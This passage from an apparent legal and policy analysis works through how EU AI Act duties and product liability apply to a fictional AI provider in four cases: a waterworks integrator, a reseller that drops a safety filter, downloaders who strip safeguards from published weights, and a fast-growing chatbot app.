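| A downloader removes the safeguards | Large if no comparable model is available | Almost certain | High about the practice, low about the person | Complete before publication, very little afterwards |
| The provider's own app grows tenfold | Large for harms that the app itself causes | High | High | Almost complete |

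#### The waterworks

The fictional provider has to assess this type of use because the Code names access to critical infrastructure as a source of risk. It could forbid customers to let the model control pumps without human approval, look for function names that suggest the model is connected to pumps, and contact the customer when it finds one. The provider can't inspect every customer's equipment. The integrator decides whether the pumps have an independent safety limit, and should have the main duty to install one.

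The Act's high-risk duties for such systems will not apply until December 2027, although other laws on water safety and cybersecurity already do. Until then, the provider's own checks matter more than the Act's split of duties between provider and integrator suggests, particularly if the integrator is a small firm with little AI experience.

Suppose the model sets the wrong chlorine level, making residents ill and ruining equipment. The residents lose €400,000 and the waterworks loses €2.6 million (invented figures). The Product Liability Directive covers only the residents' losses. The provider might have to pay for these if the model was defective, but not if it proves that the defect came from the integrator's design. The waterworks would have to rely on its contracts to recover its own losses.

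#### The reseller

A reseller's filter is part of the reason the fictional provider considered the risk acceptable, so the provider can't leave it to trust. It can send harmless test requests that the filter ought to block. Suppose the reseller drops the filter on 5% of its servers, and the provider sends 100 test requests to randomly chosen servers. The chance that at least one gets through is:

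1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Testing whether a reseller has kept the safety filter takes little effort, so a provider has a poor excuse for not knowing that it is missing. Once the provider finds out, it should require the reseller to restore the filter or suspend the reseller's access. The reseller deserves most of the blame if it secretly broke the contract, but the provider deserves more of it if the contract never required the filter or if nobody checked for a year.

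Compensation depends on whether the filter formed part of the product. If it did, the reseller may have substantially modified the product and so count as a manufacturer itself. The provider could argue that the defect arose later, but this defence may fail because the provider can still update the model. If both companies are liable, a victim can claim from either, and a provider that pays can then try to recover the reseller's share.

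#### The downloader

A provider that publishes a model can be almost certain that someone will remove its safeguards, even if it can't know who. Its duty to assess the risk therefore applies in full. Its duty to reduce the risk applies mainly before publication, because copies can't be recalled afterwards. If someone uses the model to commit a crime, their guilt doesn't excuse a provider that published it without testing what a criminal could do with it.

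Victims would still find it hard to get compensation from the provider. They would have to show that the original model was defective, and a court may not accept that the public is entitled to expect a model to stay safe after a criminal has deliberately retrained it. The directive's allowance for foreseeable misuse seems meant for ordinary carelessness. The criminal would be liable but may be impossible to trace or unable to pay.

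The earlier estimate for the hospital attack was 0.4 expected successes a year with downloaded weights, each causing €20–100 million in damage, so the expected damage is €8–40 million a year. If the provider would pay none of it, the prospect of lawsuits gives it little reason to keep the weights private. The incentive then has to come mostly from the duties under the AI Act and the fines for breaching them.

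#### The growing app

If the fictional provider's app grows from 8 million to 80 million users, the company reaches the people affected directly, without an integrator or modifier. The provider sees the growth, chooses the app's features and profits from the audience. It has to reassess the risk and reduce it if necessary, and all three views of responsibility support that conclusion.

A defect harms more people as a product gains users, although growth itself doesn't make a product defective. If the app causes a medically recognised psychological injury in one user per million each year, growing from 8 million to 80 million users raises the number of people injured each year from 8 to 80 (invented figures). Each could claim compensation, but proving that a chatbot caused an illness may be difficult even with the new presumptions.

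The law gives people much less protection against small effects on many people, such as those of a model's political slant. The directive does not cover a change of opinion as damage, however many users are affected. The main protection under these rules is therefore the provider's duty to assess and reduce the risk, which applies only if the provider or the AI Office regards the risk as systemic.
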